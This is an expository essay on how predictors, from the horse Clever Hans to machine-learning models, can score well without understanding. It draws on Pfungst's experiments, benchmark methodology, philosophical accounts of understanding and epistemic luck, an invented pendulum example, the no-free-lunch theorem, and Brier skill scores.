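# How predictors succeed without understanding: simple regions, shortcuts and lookup tables

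## What it means to predict well without understanding

A predictor is anything that takes a case and returns a prediction: a rule of thumb, a scientific theory, a person, a trained computer model. A predictor can often be right without having grasped anything about its subject. The cases may be so easy that a crude rule is enough, the predictor may rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer, or it may have the answers stored. This can mislead people, because they mostly judge predictors by how often they are right and tend to treat a good record as a sign of understanding. Psychologists ran into this problem long before computers existed. Their standard example, which machine-learning researchers have since borrowed, is a horse called Clever Hans.

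### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans every day in a Berlin courtyard for free. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot or moving his head, and he seemed to be able to add, spell, tell the time and pick the wrong note out of a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. That September, a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks and found none.

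The psychologist Carl Stumpf, who had sat on the commission, then began a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911 in English) compares tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which he did not. In one series, Hans saw a numeral on a card that no person present could see. He tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such tests, against 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the numeral. When the card showed an 8, for example, Hans tapped 14 times, but he tapped 8 times once von Osten knew what was on the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each sum knowing the result. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or an unfamiliar set-up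 was unlikely to explain the failures.

He also varied whether Hans could see the questioner, using blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when the questioner was in view, but only 2 of 35 when the questioner was certainly out of view. An earlier round with smaller blinders was inconclusive, because in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had looked past the edge. Hans's answers in those 39 tests were 72% correct, and von Osten, who counted them as tests without sight, concluded that Hans did not need to see anyone.

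Hans responded to movements of the questioner's head. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and the horse began to tap. At the right number the questioner's head jerked upward, too slightly for most onlookers to notice, and the horse stopped. The questioners did this without meaning to. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave the same result. They are probably the best evidence in the book, because they show that Hans followed the cue even when it led to a wrong answer.

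Some contemporaries thought instead that Hans had learned a great many answers by heart. To test this, Pfungst had someone tell the horse a number or a day of the week while the questioner was away, and the questioner then came back and asked for it. Hans got only 2 out of 10 right, which counted against the memory explanation, and one of those was a 3, which he tended to tap whatever the question. His admirers had already noticed that he did badly with people who did not know the answer, but they attributed this to his character, believing that he sensed the person's ignorance and lost respect.

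### Training data, test data and benchmarks

A predictor's test region is the range of cases on which someone scores it. Until that autumn, Hans's test region consisted almost entirely of questions from people who knew the answer and stood where he could see them. His high score in that region was genuine, and it would have stayed high as long as nobody tested him outside it.

Machine-learning researchers score predictors more systematically, but the same difficulty remains. A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match a set of worked examples, the training data. Researchers then score the model on test data, which are examples not used in training. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split between training and test data the one simple trick that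 machine learning depends on. Researchers usually collect one set of examples and randomly set part of it aside for testing.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out exactly what the trick buys. The researcher computes the average error on n test examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ a measure of how bad a given miss is. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over everything the same source of examples might ever supply. The first number is a sound estimate of the second if the test examples are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and if there are enough of them.

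None of these conditions concerns how the model arrives at its answers. A random split also puts the same regularities, including accidental ones, in both the training and test data. Suppose von Osten had written down every question that he and his friends put to Hans, trained a second horse on a random half and tested it on the rest. The questioner's jerk of the head would have been present in both halves, so the second horse would have passed.

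A predictor can do worse when the cases it meets differ from those it trained on, a change researchers call a distribution shift. A diagnostic model undergoes one when it moves to a hospital with different scanners, and Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a weather model does too when the climate changes. Even a very slight shift can reduce accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues imitated the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to measure progress in computer vision. Well-known models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, and Recht's group attributed most of the drop to small differences in how the two teams had gathered their photographs. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the old scores still indicated which models were better, even though they overstated how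 good each one was.

A benchmark, such as ImageNet, is a fixed set of test items that people use to score and compare models, normally with an agreed metric and a public ranking. To interpret a benchmark score, researchers compare it with that of a trivial baseline, a deliberately crude predictor such as "no change" or "the most common answer". *DummyClassifier*, in the widely used software library scikit-learn, makes its predictions without using the input features. If nine patients in ten are healthy, answering "healthy" every time scores 90%, so a model that scores 91% is only slightly better than that. Hans's habitual 3 was a baseline of this sort, which is why Pfungst gave him so little credit for the one he got right. Beating such a baseline is evidence that a predictor uses something in the input, but it doesn't show what.

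### A working definition of understanding

To say that Hans predicted without understanding, one needs some account of what he lacked. Philosophers have offered many and agree on none. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes one meant to fit machines and people alike, and it has the advantage of being definite enough to apply. On this account an agent understands some property of a target system insofar as four conditions hold:

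1. The agent contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target. "Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so the model may idealise, or even be false in places.
2. The model tracks the property systematically, without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the target.
4. The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

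Freeborn's example is a physics student with a sample of decaying barium. The student's model is the equation dN/dt = −λN, which says that the number of nuclei N falls at a rate proportional to how many remain. The bridge principles identify t with time on the laboratory clock and N with the expected number of undecayed nuclei, and they set λ from a measured half-life. With the equation and these principles, the student can calculate the expected count at any later time. Another student who had only copied down last week's counts would have accurate numbers for that week but would fail the second condition.

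The third and fourth conditions matter more for machines than they may seem to. A trained network on its own only turns numbers into other numbers. It needs fixed steps to convert the world into inputs and its outputs into claims, and Freeborn counts those steps as part of the agent. A fact that an outside scientist can extract from a network's internal workings does not count towards the network's understanding if the network as deployed does not use it.

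To test for memorising, Freeborn suggests changing features of the case that should make no difference to the property and checking whether the predictions stay the same. A companion check looks at description length, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis together with the data it leaves unexplained. To understand something, then, is to have an internal model that tracks the structure producing the answers, so that you keep succeeding after changes that leave that structure intact.

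Understanding in this sense is always of a particular property, and it comes in degrees. Hans had no grasp of arithmetic, but he arguably understood a fair amount about people's head movements. Freeborn places pure memorising at one end of a scale and a compact, widely applicable model at the other, with most real systems somewhere between.

For Woodward (1997), by contrast, a good explanation lets its owner answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A barometer shows why this interventionist view is stricter. A falling needle is a good sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(storm | needle low) is high while P(storm | do(needle low)) is no higher than usual, where "do" means that someone has set the needle rather than just observed it. Freeborn treats such causal understanding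 as a further kind, which the four conditions do not strictly require.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give a practical reason to care about the difference. They imagine a doctor with a puzzling patient and a model that scores 95% on a benchmark of diagnoses. The model could reach that score while relying heavily on superficial cues. The doctor also can't look up how the model did on similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. She has to ask how the model produces its answer, for instance whether its outputs would change with the things that an intervention on the disease would change.

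Some researchers think that an internal model, even a causal one, is not enough for understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) borrow Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment of a computer built out of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracked every domino could predict this and trace the causes from neighbour to neighbour, but it would still miss that the domino stays standing because 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi accept that a model that also represented primality would answer the objection, but they think that including this stretches the idea of a world model until it explains little. They do not claim that machines cannot understand. *Grounding* theorists, whose position *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises, hold that internal representations mean nothing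 until they are suitably connected to perception and action. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have, and attributes none of the second kind to language models.

These disagreements are mostly about what understanding requires beyond a good internal model. Hans does not come close to having one, and neither do many better-regarded predictors. Freeborn's thin definition seems to be enough for sorting such cases, with Woodward's question about what would have happened useful for the harder ones.

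### Four predictors and a workshop full of pendulums

In an invented example, a workshop's pendulums are all either 1 m long with a brass bob or 0.25 m long with a steel bob. Nobody swings them more than 10 degrees from the vertical. The task is to predict the period T, the time one full swing takes, there and back.

Predictor A calculates the period of every pendulum, however wide the swing, as T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Predictor B checks the metal of the bob and predicts 2 seconds for brass and 1 second for steel. Predictor C looks up the pendulum's catalogue number and gives the period that somebody once timed for that pendulum. Predictor D takes the length and the starting angle and solves the full equation of motion, θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical and θ″ is its acceleration.

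For an ideal pendulum without air resistance, released at 10 degrees, the answers are these:

| Predictor | What it uses | 1 m, brass | 0.25 m, steel | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | length | 2.006 s | 1.003 s | 0.2% |
| B | metal of the bob | 2.000 s | 1.000 s | 0.5% |
| C | catalogue number | 2.006 to 2.010 s, depending on the swing timed | 1.003 to 1.005 s | 0.2% |
| D | length and starting angle | 2.010 s | 1.005 s | practically none |

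The worst of these errors is a hundredth of a second on a two-second swing, well below what a person with a stopwatch can detect. A baseline that always answered 1.5 seconds would be off by about 25% on the long pendulums and 50% on the short ones, so all four predictors easily beat it. Testing on a random split would not separate them either. If the workshop shuffles its log of timed swings and holds half of them back, brass still correlates with length in both halves, all the swings are still narrow, and the same catalogue numbers appear in both halves because each pendulum has many entries. The test score is a fair estimate of how each predictor will do on more swings of these pendulums in this workshop, but the only reason to prefer D to B on that score is a half-percent difference in error.

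Yet the four succeed for different reasons. A does well because the workshop is a simple region, a range of cases in which the target varies so little or so regularly that a crude rule predicts it well. Below 10 degrees, the width of the swing hardly affects the period, so a rule that ignores width loses almost no accuracy. If the narrowness of the swings played no part in how A got its formula, A is also a lucky rule.

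B relies on a spurious correlation, an association that holds in the data at hand but not across the intended range of use, here pendulums in general. A learned rule that relies on a spurious correlation is called a shortcut, and both B and Hans use one. Length is a core feature because it affects the period of any pendulum, whereas the metal is correlated with length only because of how this workshop happened to buy its stock.

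C is a lookup table, which stores cases and their answers but has no rule for producing the answers. Some people in 1904 thought Hans worked this way.

A is harder to classify than B and C. It uses a core feature, and its formula follows from D's equation when the angle is small enough to treat sin θ as equal to θ. On Freeborn's scale, A arguably has some understanding of narrow swings, while B and C have almost none of any swing. But A has nothing to mark where its formula stops working. That gap wouldn't hurt its predictions until someone swung a pendulum wide. Similarly, B would predict well until someone hung a brass bob on a short string, and C until someone brought in a pendulum with no number on it.

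## When a correct prediction counts as luck

Someone who uses predictor A's pendulum formula without knowing that it is accurate only for narrow swings will still be right every time in a workshop where every swing is narrow. This can be called luck, though it differs from guessing a coin toss correctly because the next prediction will be right too. Philosophers of knowledge have studied for decades what it means to be right by luck. They mostly discuss single beliefs, but much of what they say also applies to rules.

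### Luck in single beliefs

The simplest case is a guess. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, William flips a coin and believes, for no particular reason, that it will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but he didn't know that the coin would land tails.

A person can have good reasons for a correct belief and still be right by luck. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a case that Bertrand Russell published in 1948. A person sees a clock that reads noon and correctly concludes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. A stopped clock is a predictor that always gives the same answer, and this person happened to check it at one of the two moments in the day when that answer is right.

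In 1963 Edmund Gettier used cases like this to argue against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of them, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, with no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore justified and true, but nearly every philosopher who has considered the case denies that it is knowledge.

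The barn façade case comes from Carl Ginet, and Alvin Goldman published it in 1976. Henry drives through a county full of barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He looks at the one real barn and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is fine and a real barn causes his belief, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at almost any other "barn" nearby.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses the difference between these cases to separate two kinds of luck. Intervening luck comes between the belief and the fact, as when someone mistakes a rock for a sheep and believes there is a sheep in the field, and a real sheep is standing behind the rock. Environmental luck leaves the link between belief and fact intact, but the same way of forming beliefs could easily have gone wrong in those surroundings. Gordon (2008), in *The Key Characteristics of Understanding and the Nature of its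 Value*, recounts Pritchard's comparison with an archer who picks a target and hits it by skill, while force fields protect every other target on the range. Her shot was an achievement, although she could easily have picked a protected target and missed.

The ignorant user of the pendulum formula is closer to Henry and the archer than to Smith. This person's luck comes from the workshop, because the formula uses length, which does determine the period of a narrow swing.

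### The safety condition

Many philosophers describe what these people lack as safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong. Put in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, S's belief that p is safe if

in all nearby worlds where S believes p in the same way, p is true.

A world is nearby if it differs only a little from the actual one. Russell's clock-watcher fails the condition because he could easily have looked at the clock ten minutes earlier, and Henry fails it because he could easily have looked at a façade instead. Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false belief in any nearby world, while Pritchard allows none in the closest worlds but a few in those slightly further off.

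The definition of a safe belief doesn't settle how near a world must be to count as "nearby". The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Juan Comesaña's example of a Halloween party. The host wants to keep a man called Michael away, so Judy gives every guest correct directions but has orders to mislead Michael. One guest very nearly came in a lifelike Michael costume, and Judy would then have misled that guest too. Whether the guest's belief about the location was safe depends on whether the world with the costume is near enough. Williamson accepts that we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can decide whether their belief was safe.

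A belief can also be safe and still true by luck, and this problem matters more for predictors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* reports an example by Avram Hiller and Ram Neta. Smith again believes falsely that Jones owns a Ford, and this time infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Smith knows nothing about Brown's music, but Brown has no talent, and there is no nearby world in which he wins. The belief is safe because Smith could not easily have been wrong, but Smith's evidence has no bearing on why it is true.

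Mylan Engel's 1992 definition handles this case better. Engel calls a person veritically lucky when, given that person's evidence, the belief is true only by luck. By this standard Smith is lucky, and so is the ignorant user of the pendulum formula, even in a workshop where pendulums never swing wide. All of the user's predictions there are safe, but the user has no evidence of what makes them safe.

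### Does understanding survive environmental luck?

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that luck of these kinds rules out knowledge, but they disagree about whether it also rules out understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that it does not. He imagines a reader who learns from a book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America and can answer every relevant question correctly. In his view, the reader's understanding depends on grasping how the facts fit together, even if the reader's beliefs are true by accident.

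Pritchard agrees only in part. Suppose your house has burned down and you ask a fire officer why. She gives you the correct explanation, but everyone else in uniform nearby is on the way to a costume party and would have made something up. Pritchard thinks you understand why the house burned, although you don't know why. If you had asked one of the partygoers, and they had made up the right explanation by chance, Pritchard thinks you would have neither understanding nor knowledge. So he thinks understanding is compatible with environmental luck, as in the first case, but not with intervening luck, as in the second. Rohwer (2014), in *Lucky understanding without knowledge*, sides with Kvanvig and argues that the partygoer case seems to rule out understanding only because all the information comes from a single bad source. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, holds that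 understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can defeat both.

The fire officer case may not be a good test. *Reassessing Lucky Understanding* (Belkoniene, 2022) notes that, according to critics, the partygoers would have told you something different. You were lucky in the evidence you got, and that kind of luck is usually harmless. A bank teller who glimpses a robber's face when the mask slips is lucky to see it, but she still knows who the robber is.

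Boyd (2020), in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, therefore constructed a case in which the evidence would have been the same even where the conclusion was false. Claudius comes home to find all the houses in his neighbourhood on fire. He stops at Nero's, where a competent electrician tells him truthfully that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. Claudius correctly infers that the wires overheated and set the wood alight. But officials had fitted a new type of breaker box in every house except Nero's, and the new boxes start fires by throwing sparks onto stored material. At any other house, Claudius would have heard the same words, drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Boyd concludes that Claudius does not understand even Nero's fire, because understanding one case requires being able to explain the cases one takes to be similar.

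Belkoniene replies that Boyd has treated two abilities as one. Claudius can explain any fire that really is like Nero's, but he can't tell which fires those are. Belkoniene compares this with the history of crystals. Crystals make sharp patterns when they scatter X-rays, and physicists explained these patterns by the regular repetition of the crystals' atoms. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported equally sharp patterns from materials whose atoms do not repeat in this way. The explanation still held for ordinary crystals, but the discovery showed that physicists had been wrong about how widely it applied.

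Kareem Khalifa takes a middle position, that lucky understanding is real but always inferior to the understanding that knowledge would provide. In his example, the firefighter Fiona correctly blames a breaker box, while her colleague Carmen also takes voltmeter readings that rule out a shorted wire. Belkoniene objects that Fiona had good reason to suspect the wire too, so her problem may be weak justification rather than luck. Belkoniene thinks that if Fiona had no such reason, she would grasp what actually happened as well as Carmen does.

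Belkoniene seems to be right about the single case, at least under the working definition, on which understanding means succeeding even after changes that leave the underlying structure intact. A new type of breaker box changes that structure, so the definition doesn't require Claudius's explanation to work there. But someone can have a good model of a case without knowing where the model stops working. Claudius would apply his explanation next door without hesitating, and a predictor's user can make the same mistake.

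### From single beliefs to rules

A rule makes many predictions, so luck can enter at more points than it can in a single guess. A lucky guess, like William's, is a single right answer that nothing in the predictor's method made likely. Repetition exposes this kind of luck, because William has an even chance of being right about the next toss but only one chance in 1,024 of being right about all of the next ten.

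Luck in the test region corresponds to Henry's luck with the barn. The rule does well because the test cases happen to suit it, and whoever chose the rule did not know this. Repeating the test does not rule out luck, because the ignorant user could time ten thousand more swings in the same workshop and the formula would pass every time.

Luck of selection arises when somebody looks through many records and picks out the best. Suppose that 1,000 people each call ten tosses of a fair coin. Each person's chance of a perfect record is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The chance that nobody manages it is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.38, so the chance that at least one person does is about 62%. On average, about eleven people get nine or more right. A newspaper that interviewed only a perfect caller might report that the odds against such a record were a thousand to one. That is about right for any one caller,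 but the newspaper was more likely than not to find a perfect caller among the 1,000. On the next ten tosses, that caller can expect to get five right.

A longer test largely removes luck of selection. With 100 tosses each, the best of the 1,000 callers will typically get about 66% right, and with 10,000 tosses less than 52%. This is one reason researchers can often compare many models on the same data without badly overestimating the best one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, found that choosing between learning algorithms by their scores on held-back data caused little overfitting, even with many candidates. But more data from the workshop would never reveal that the pendulum formula fails for wide swings.

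### The engineer and the novice

Two people in the workshop use the formula T = 2π√(L/g) to predict a pendulum's period. The engineer measured the widest swing before choosing the formula. She knows that the true period is longer than the formula's by a fraction of roughly θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the starting angle in radians. At 10 degrees the difference is about 0.2%, which she decided was acceptable. The novice copied the formula from a poster that didn't mention swing size. For a year, they make identical predictions and so get identical scores.

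Then a customer orders a 1 m pendulum that will swing out to 60 degrees. Its true period is 2.15 seconds, but the formula gives 2.01, about 7% too short. The engineer switches to the full equation of motion, while the novice keeps using the formula.

The customer's order exposed a difference between the engineer and the novice that had been there all year. If the workshop's pendulums had swung wide from the start, the engineer would have chosen another rule, while the novice would have copied the same one from the poster. Both used the same rule, but only the novice was lucky that it worked, because his choice didn't depend on how wide the pendulums swung. Inspecting the formula could not have revealed this. An expert who always says "nothing will happen" can be lucky in the same way through a quiet decade, and so can a physicist whose theory has only been tested on easy cases.

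This suggests testing for luck by asking whether the person would have chosen a different rule if the region had not been simple. The test resembles sensitivity, a condition on knowledge that Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, which says that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Most philosophers now reject sensitivity, partly because of examples like one by Jonathan Vogel. You know that the 72 golfers in a tournament won't all hit a hole-in-one at the same difficult hole, although you would believe this even if they were about to do it. The test for lucky rules has similar exceptions, so it is a useful guide but not a definition. Suppose the engineer had inspected the metal stops that keep every pendulum within 10 degrees. She would still have used the formula if all the stops had failed that morning in a freak accident, but it would be harsh to call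 her lucky on an ordinary day.

Avoiding luck is much easier than understanding. Suppose a teacher gives an apprentice the formula after seeing that the workshop's swings are narrow. The apprentice may understand no more than the novice does, but his success isn't luck, because the teacher chose the formula to suit those swings. Similarly, if training a model on the workshop's log produces this formula, it does so because the formula fits narrow swings, so the model's success on further narrow swings isn't luck either. If someone then uses the model in another workshop without checking the swings, and they happen to be narrow too, its success there is luck. Clever Hans's success in his courtyard wasn't luck, since he had learned to watch people's heads because it worked there.

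### The objection that all induction is luck

The engineer learned her mechanics from past cases, and she trusts that pendulums will go on behaving as they have. A sceptic can argue that this makes her as lucky as the novice:

1. Anyone who chooses a rule for unseen cases has only seen cases to go on.
2. For any set of seen cases, some rules fit all of them equally well but disagree about the unseen ones.
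3. The seen cases favour one of these rules over another only if the unseen cases resemble them in the relevant respects.
4. Nobody can support that assumption without arguing in a circle, since the evidence for it is that it has held in the past.
5. So nothing in how anyone chooses a rule tracks whether the unseen cases will suit it.
6. If a rule succeeds when nothing in how someone chose it tracked this, its success is luck.
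7. So every rule that succeeds on unseen cases is lucky, including the engineer's.

The circle in premise 4 is David Hume's argument, from the eighteenth century. The best-known illustration of premise 2 is the word "grue", which Nelson Goodman invented in 1955. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same record, but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. A similar rule for a pendulum would give T = 2π√(L/g) until the end of next year and twice that afterwards. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss such rules just because they mention a date, since someone who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse, would need a date to define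 "green".

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 seems to prove premise 5 mathematically. The theorem covers a finite set of inputs, each with one of two labels. A "problem" is one complete assignment of labels to inputs. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and is scored only on its predictions for the others. Wolpert proved that if every possible problem gets equal weight, every learner's average accuracy on the unseen inputs is exactly 50%.

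Suppose there are five inputs and a learner has seen three, all labelled "yes". The remaining two could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. A learner that continues the pattern and answers "yes" twice gets 2, 1, 1 and 0 right in these four cases, an average of one out of two. A learner that goes against the pattern and answers "no" twice gets 0, 1, 1 and 2 right, the same average. The averages are also equal for any other way of answering, and for any larger set of inputs.

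### What the replies achieve

The theorem depends on weighting all problems equally, which treats every unseen label as a coin toss, independent of anything the learner has seen. Nothing could learn in such a world, but equal weighting is a strong claim about the world, not a neutral way of admitting ignorance. A sceptic who uses the theorem to support premise 5 needs to give some reason to believe that the world is like this.

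Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are nothing like labels drawn by coin toss. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. Coin-toss labels almost never have a short program. The chance that a random string has a program at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), which for k = 21 is less than one in a million.

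Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to test whether lists of real labels can be compressed. A plain list of yes-or-no labels takes one bit per label. A model can shorten the list, because a label to which it gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to record. If a model is 90% confident each time and right nine times in ten, the average is about 0.47 bits per label. The total must also include the bits that describe the model, so a model that merely stored the answers would not make it shorter. Even with those bits included, they compressed the labels of most of the data tables they tried, and of two standard collections of small photographs, to well below the length of the plain list. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Those networks provably generalised to unseen rows, although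 such tables have no spatial pattern.

This is strong evidence that the data people work with do not come from the distribution Wolpert averaged over, and it helps explain why one kind of network can learn so many subjects.

Another reply is that the engineer does rely on something she cannot prove, but this does not put her on the novice's level. She relies on the laws of mechanics continuing to hold. The novice relies on that too, and also on one workshop's habit of swinging its pendulums narrowly, so his predictions would fail whenever hers did and in many other cases as well. The Internet Encyclopedia's *Epistemic Luck* argues similarly about knowledge. Everyone whose senses work is in some sense lucky not to live in a world where a demon deceives them, but all knowledge depends on luck of that sort, so it can't distinguish knowledge from a guess. On this view, premise 6 is wrong to treat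 the luck that everybody shares in the same way as the luck that only the novice has.

None of this breaks Hume's circle, because every dataset that Goldblum and colleagues compressed had already been collected, and concluding that the next one will be compressible too is itself an induction. Part of Goodman's problem also remains, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" built in, "green" would take longer to write. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a large dataset. But "green" and "grue" may differ by only a few bits, so the choice of language could determine which is shorter.

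Even if the world favours short rules, we still don't know which short rule to trust. In the workshop, "brass, 2 seconds; steel, 1 second" is shorter than the full equation of motion and almost as accurate, so a learner that prefers simplicity could easily settle on it.

The reply from degree is also incomplete because nobody has a good general measure of how broad a regularity is. The engineer and the novice are easy to rank because she relies on only part of what he relies on. Two people who rely on entirely different regularities may be impossible to rank. And someone who never plans to leave the workshop could reasonably say that a regularity covering only its narrow swings is broad enough.

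## Why crude rules work where the world is simple

The novice's pendulum formula worked for a year because the workshop's swings were narrow. Many other regions are also simple enough for a crude rule. A quantity may change so smoothly that a straight line fits it over a short range. An event may be so rare that "it won't happen" is nearly always right, or conditions may change so slowly that tomorrow looks much like today. Some psychologists argue that crude rules can beat elaborate ones even where the world is complicated, when data are scarce.

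### Smooth curves look straight up close

Suppose you know the value and the slope of a smooth function f at one point, a. A crude way to predict f at another point x is to carry on from a in a straight line. The line goes wrong because the slope of f changes along the way, and the second derivative, f″, measures how fast it changes. If f″ is nowhere larger than M in size between a and x, then at a distance t from a the slope has changed by at most Mt. Adding up these changes over the whole distance gives a limit on the error:

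|f(x) − f(a) − f′(a)(x − a)| ≤ (M/2)(x − a)².

The limit on the error grows with the square of the distance, so halving the range cuts the limit to a quarter. For any smooth function and any required accuracy, a straight line is accurate enough over some range.

For the pendulum, the function to look at is the true period T divided by the formula's period T₀ = 2π√(L/g). With the starting angle θ₀ in radians, *Small-Angle Period Correction Series* gives this ratio as

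T/T₀ = 1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …

The slope of the ratio is zero at θ₀ = 0, because a swing that starts on the left takes as long as one that starts on the right. The straight line is therefore flat, and following it means ignoring the width of the swing, as the novice does. The second derivative is 1/8 at zero and barely larger at 10 degrees (0.1745 radians), so the error at 10 degrees is at most about 0.1745²/16, or 0.19%. The actual error is almost exactly that. Every term in the series is positive, so the true period is always the longer one:

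| Starting angle | How much longer the true period is |
|---|---|
| 5° | 0.05% |
| 10° | 0.19% |
| 20° | 0.77% |
| 45° | 4.0% |
| 60° | 7.3% |
| 90° | 18% |

At 90 degrees, nine times the angle of 10 degrees, the θ₀²/16 term is 81 times as large, or about 15%. The later terms make up the rest.

Whether a range of pendulum swings counts as a simple region, where the small-angle formula works, depends on the accuracy needed. Cook (2026), in *How nonlinearity affects a pendulum*, imagines an instructor who immediately answers "less than 10 degrees", and thinks a proper answer must start with how the approximation affects the solution. *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* puts the limit at 7 degrees for an error under 0.1%, which is roughly what a student can measure with a stopwatch. A clockmaker needs much greater accuracy. A clock built to the formula would lose nearly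 three minutes a day if its pendulum swung out to 10 degrees.

Any smooth law looks straight over a short enough range, so a straight-line rule that fits well there is weak evidence about the law. With a stopwatch, nobody in the workshop could tell whether the period grew by θ₀²/16, shrank by the same amount or didn't depend on the width of the swing at all. Calculating the limit on the error also requires a value of M for the whole range, which someone who has only timed narrow swings doesn't have. Sometimes no such value exists. A rope, for example, stretches roughly in proportion to its load until it snaps, and measurements at light loads don't show what load will snap it.

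### Rare events and the rule "never"

Scott Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a security guard at a pillow shop. Every noise the guard hears turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

In another of Alexander's stories, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Honest vulcanologists look for slight changes in the lava and the smell of sulphur, which give some warning, but they sometimes raise false alarms. A secret cult instead consults a rock inscribed with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident cultists. After five hundred years, only cultists are left to advise her successor when the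 volcano erupts and kills everyone.

The cult's long success isn't surprising. A cultist who serves for 40 years has a 96% chance (0.999⁴⁰) of never being wrong, and the whole cult has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 years without a mistake.

To see what such a record is worth, one needs a score that takes account of how easy the task was. A common choice starts from the Brier score, which meteorologists use for forecasts stated as probabilities. If fᵢ is the probability that someone gave to an event on occasion i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if not, the Brier score over N occasions is

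BS = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The skill score compares this with the Brier score of a trivial baseline, which meteorologists call the reference forecast:

skill = 1 − BS/BS_ref.

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts no better than the reference have a skill of 0.

For the volcano, the natural reference is the base rate, a forecast of 0.1% every year. Its Brier score is 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.000999. "Never" is a forecast of zero every year, so its squared error is 0 in 999 years out of 1,000 and 1 in the other, which gives a Brier score of 0.001. It misses every eruption, but its skill relative to the base rate is only very slightly below zero.

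Now suppose an honest vulcanologist sees warning signs before 80% of eruptions, but also in 1% of quiet years. If she has to answer yes or no, she does much worse than the rock on both accuracy and the Brier score. When she sees the signs, though, the chance of an eruption is really 7.4%, and when she doesn't it is 0.02%. If she may state those probabilities, she does better than the rock:

| Forecaster | Eruptions with a warning | Correct yes/no answers | Brier score | Skill over base rate |
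|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 0% | 99.9% | 0.00100 | −0.001 |
| Vulcanologist answering yes or no | 80% | 99.0% | 0.0102 | −9.2 |
| Vulcanologist giving probabilities | 80% | n/a | 0.00094 | 0.06 |

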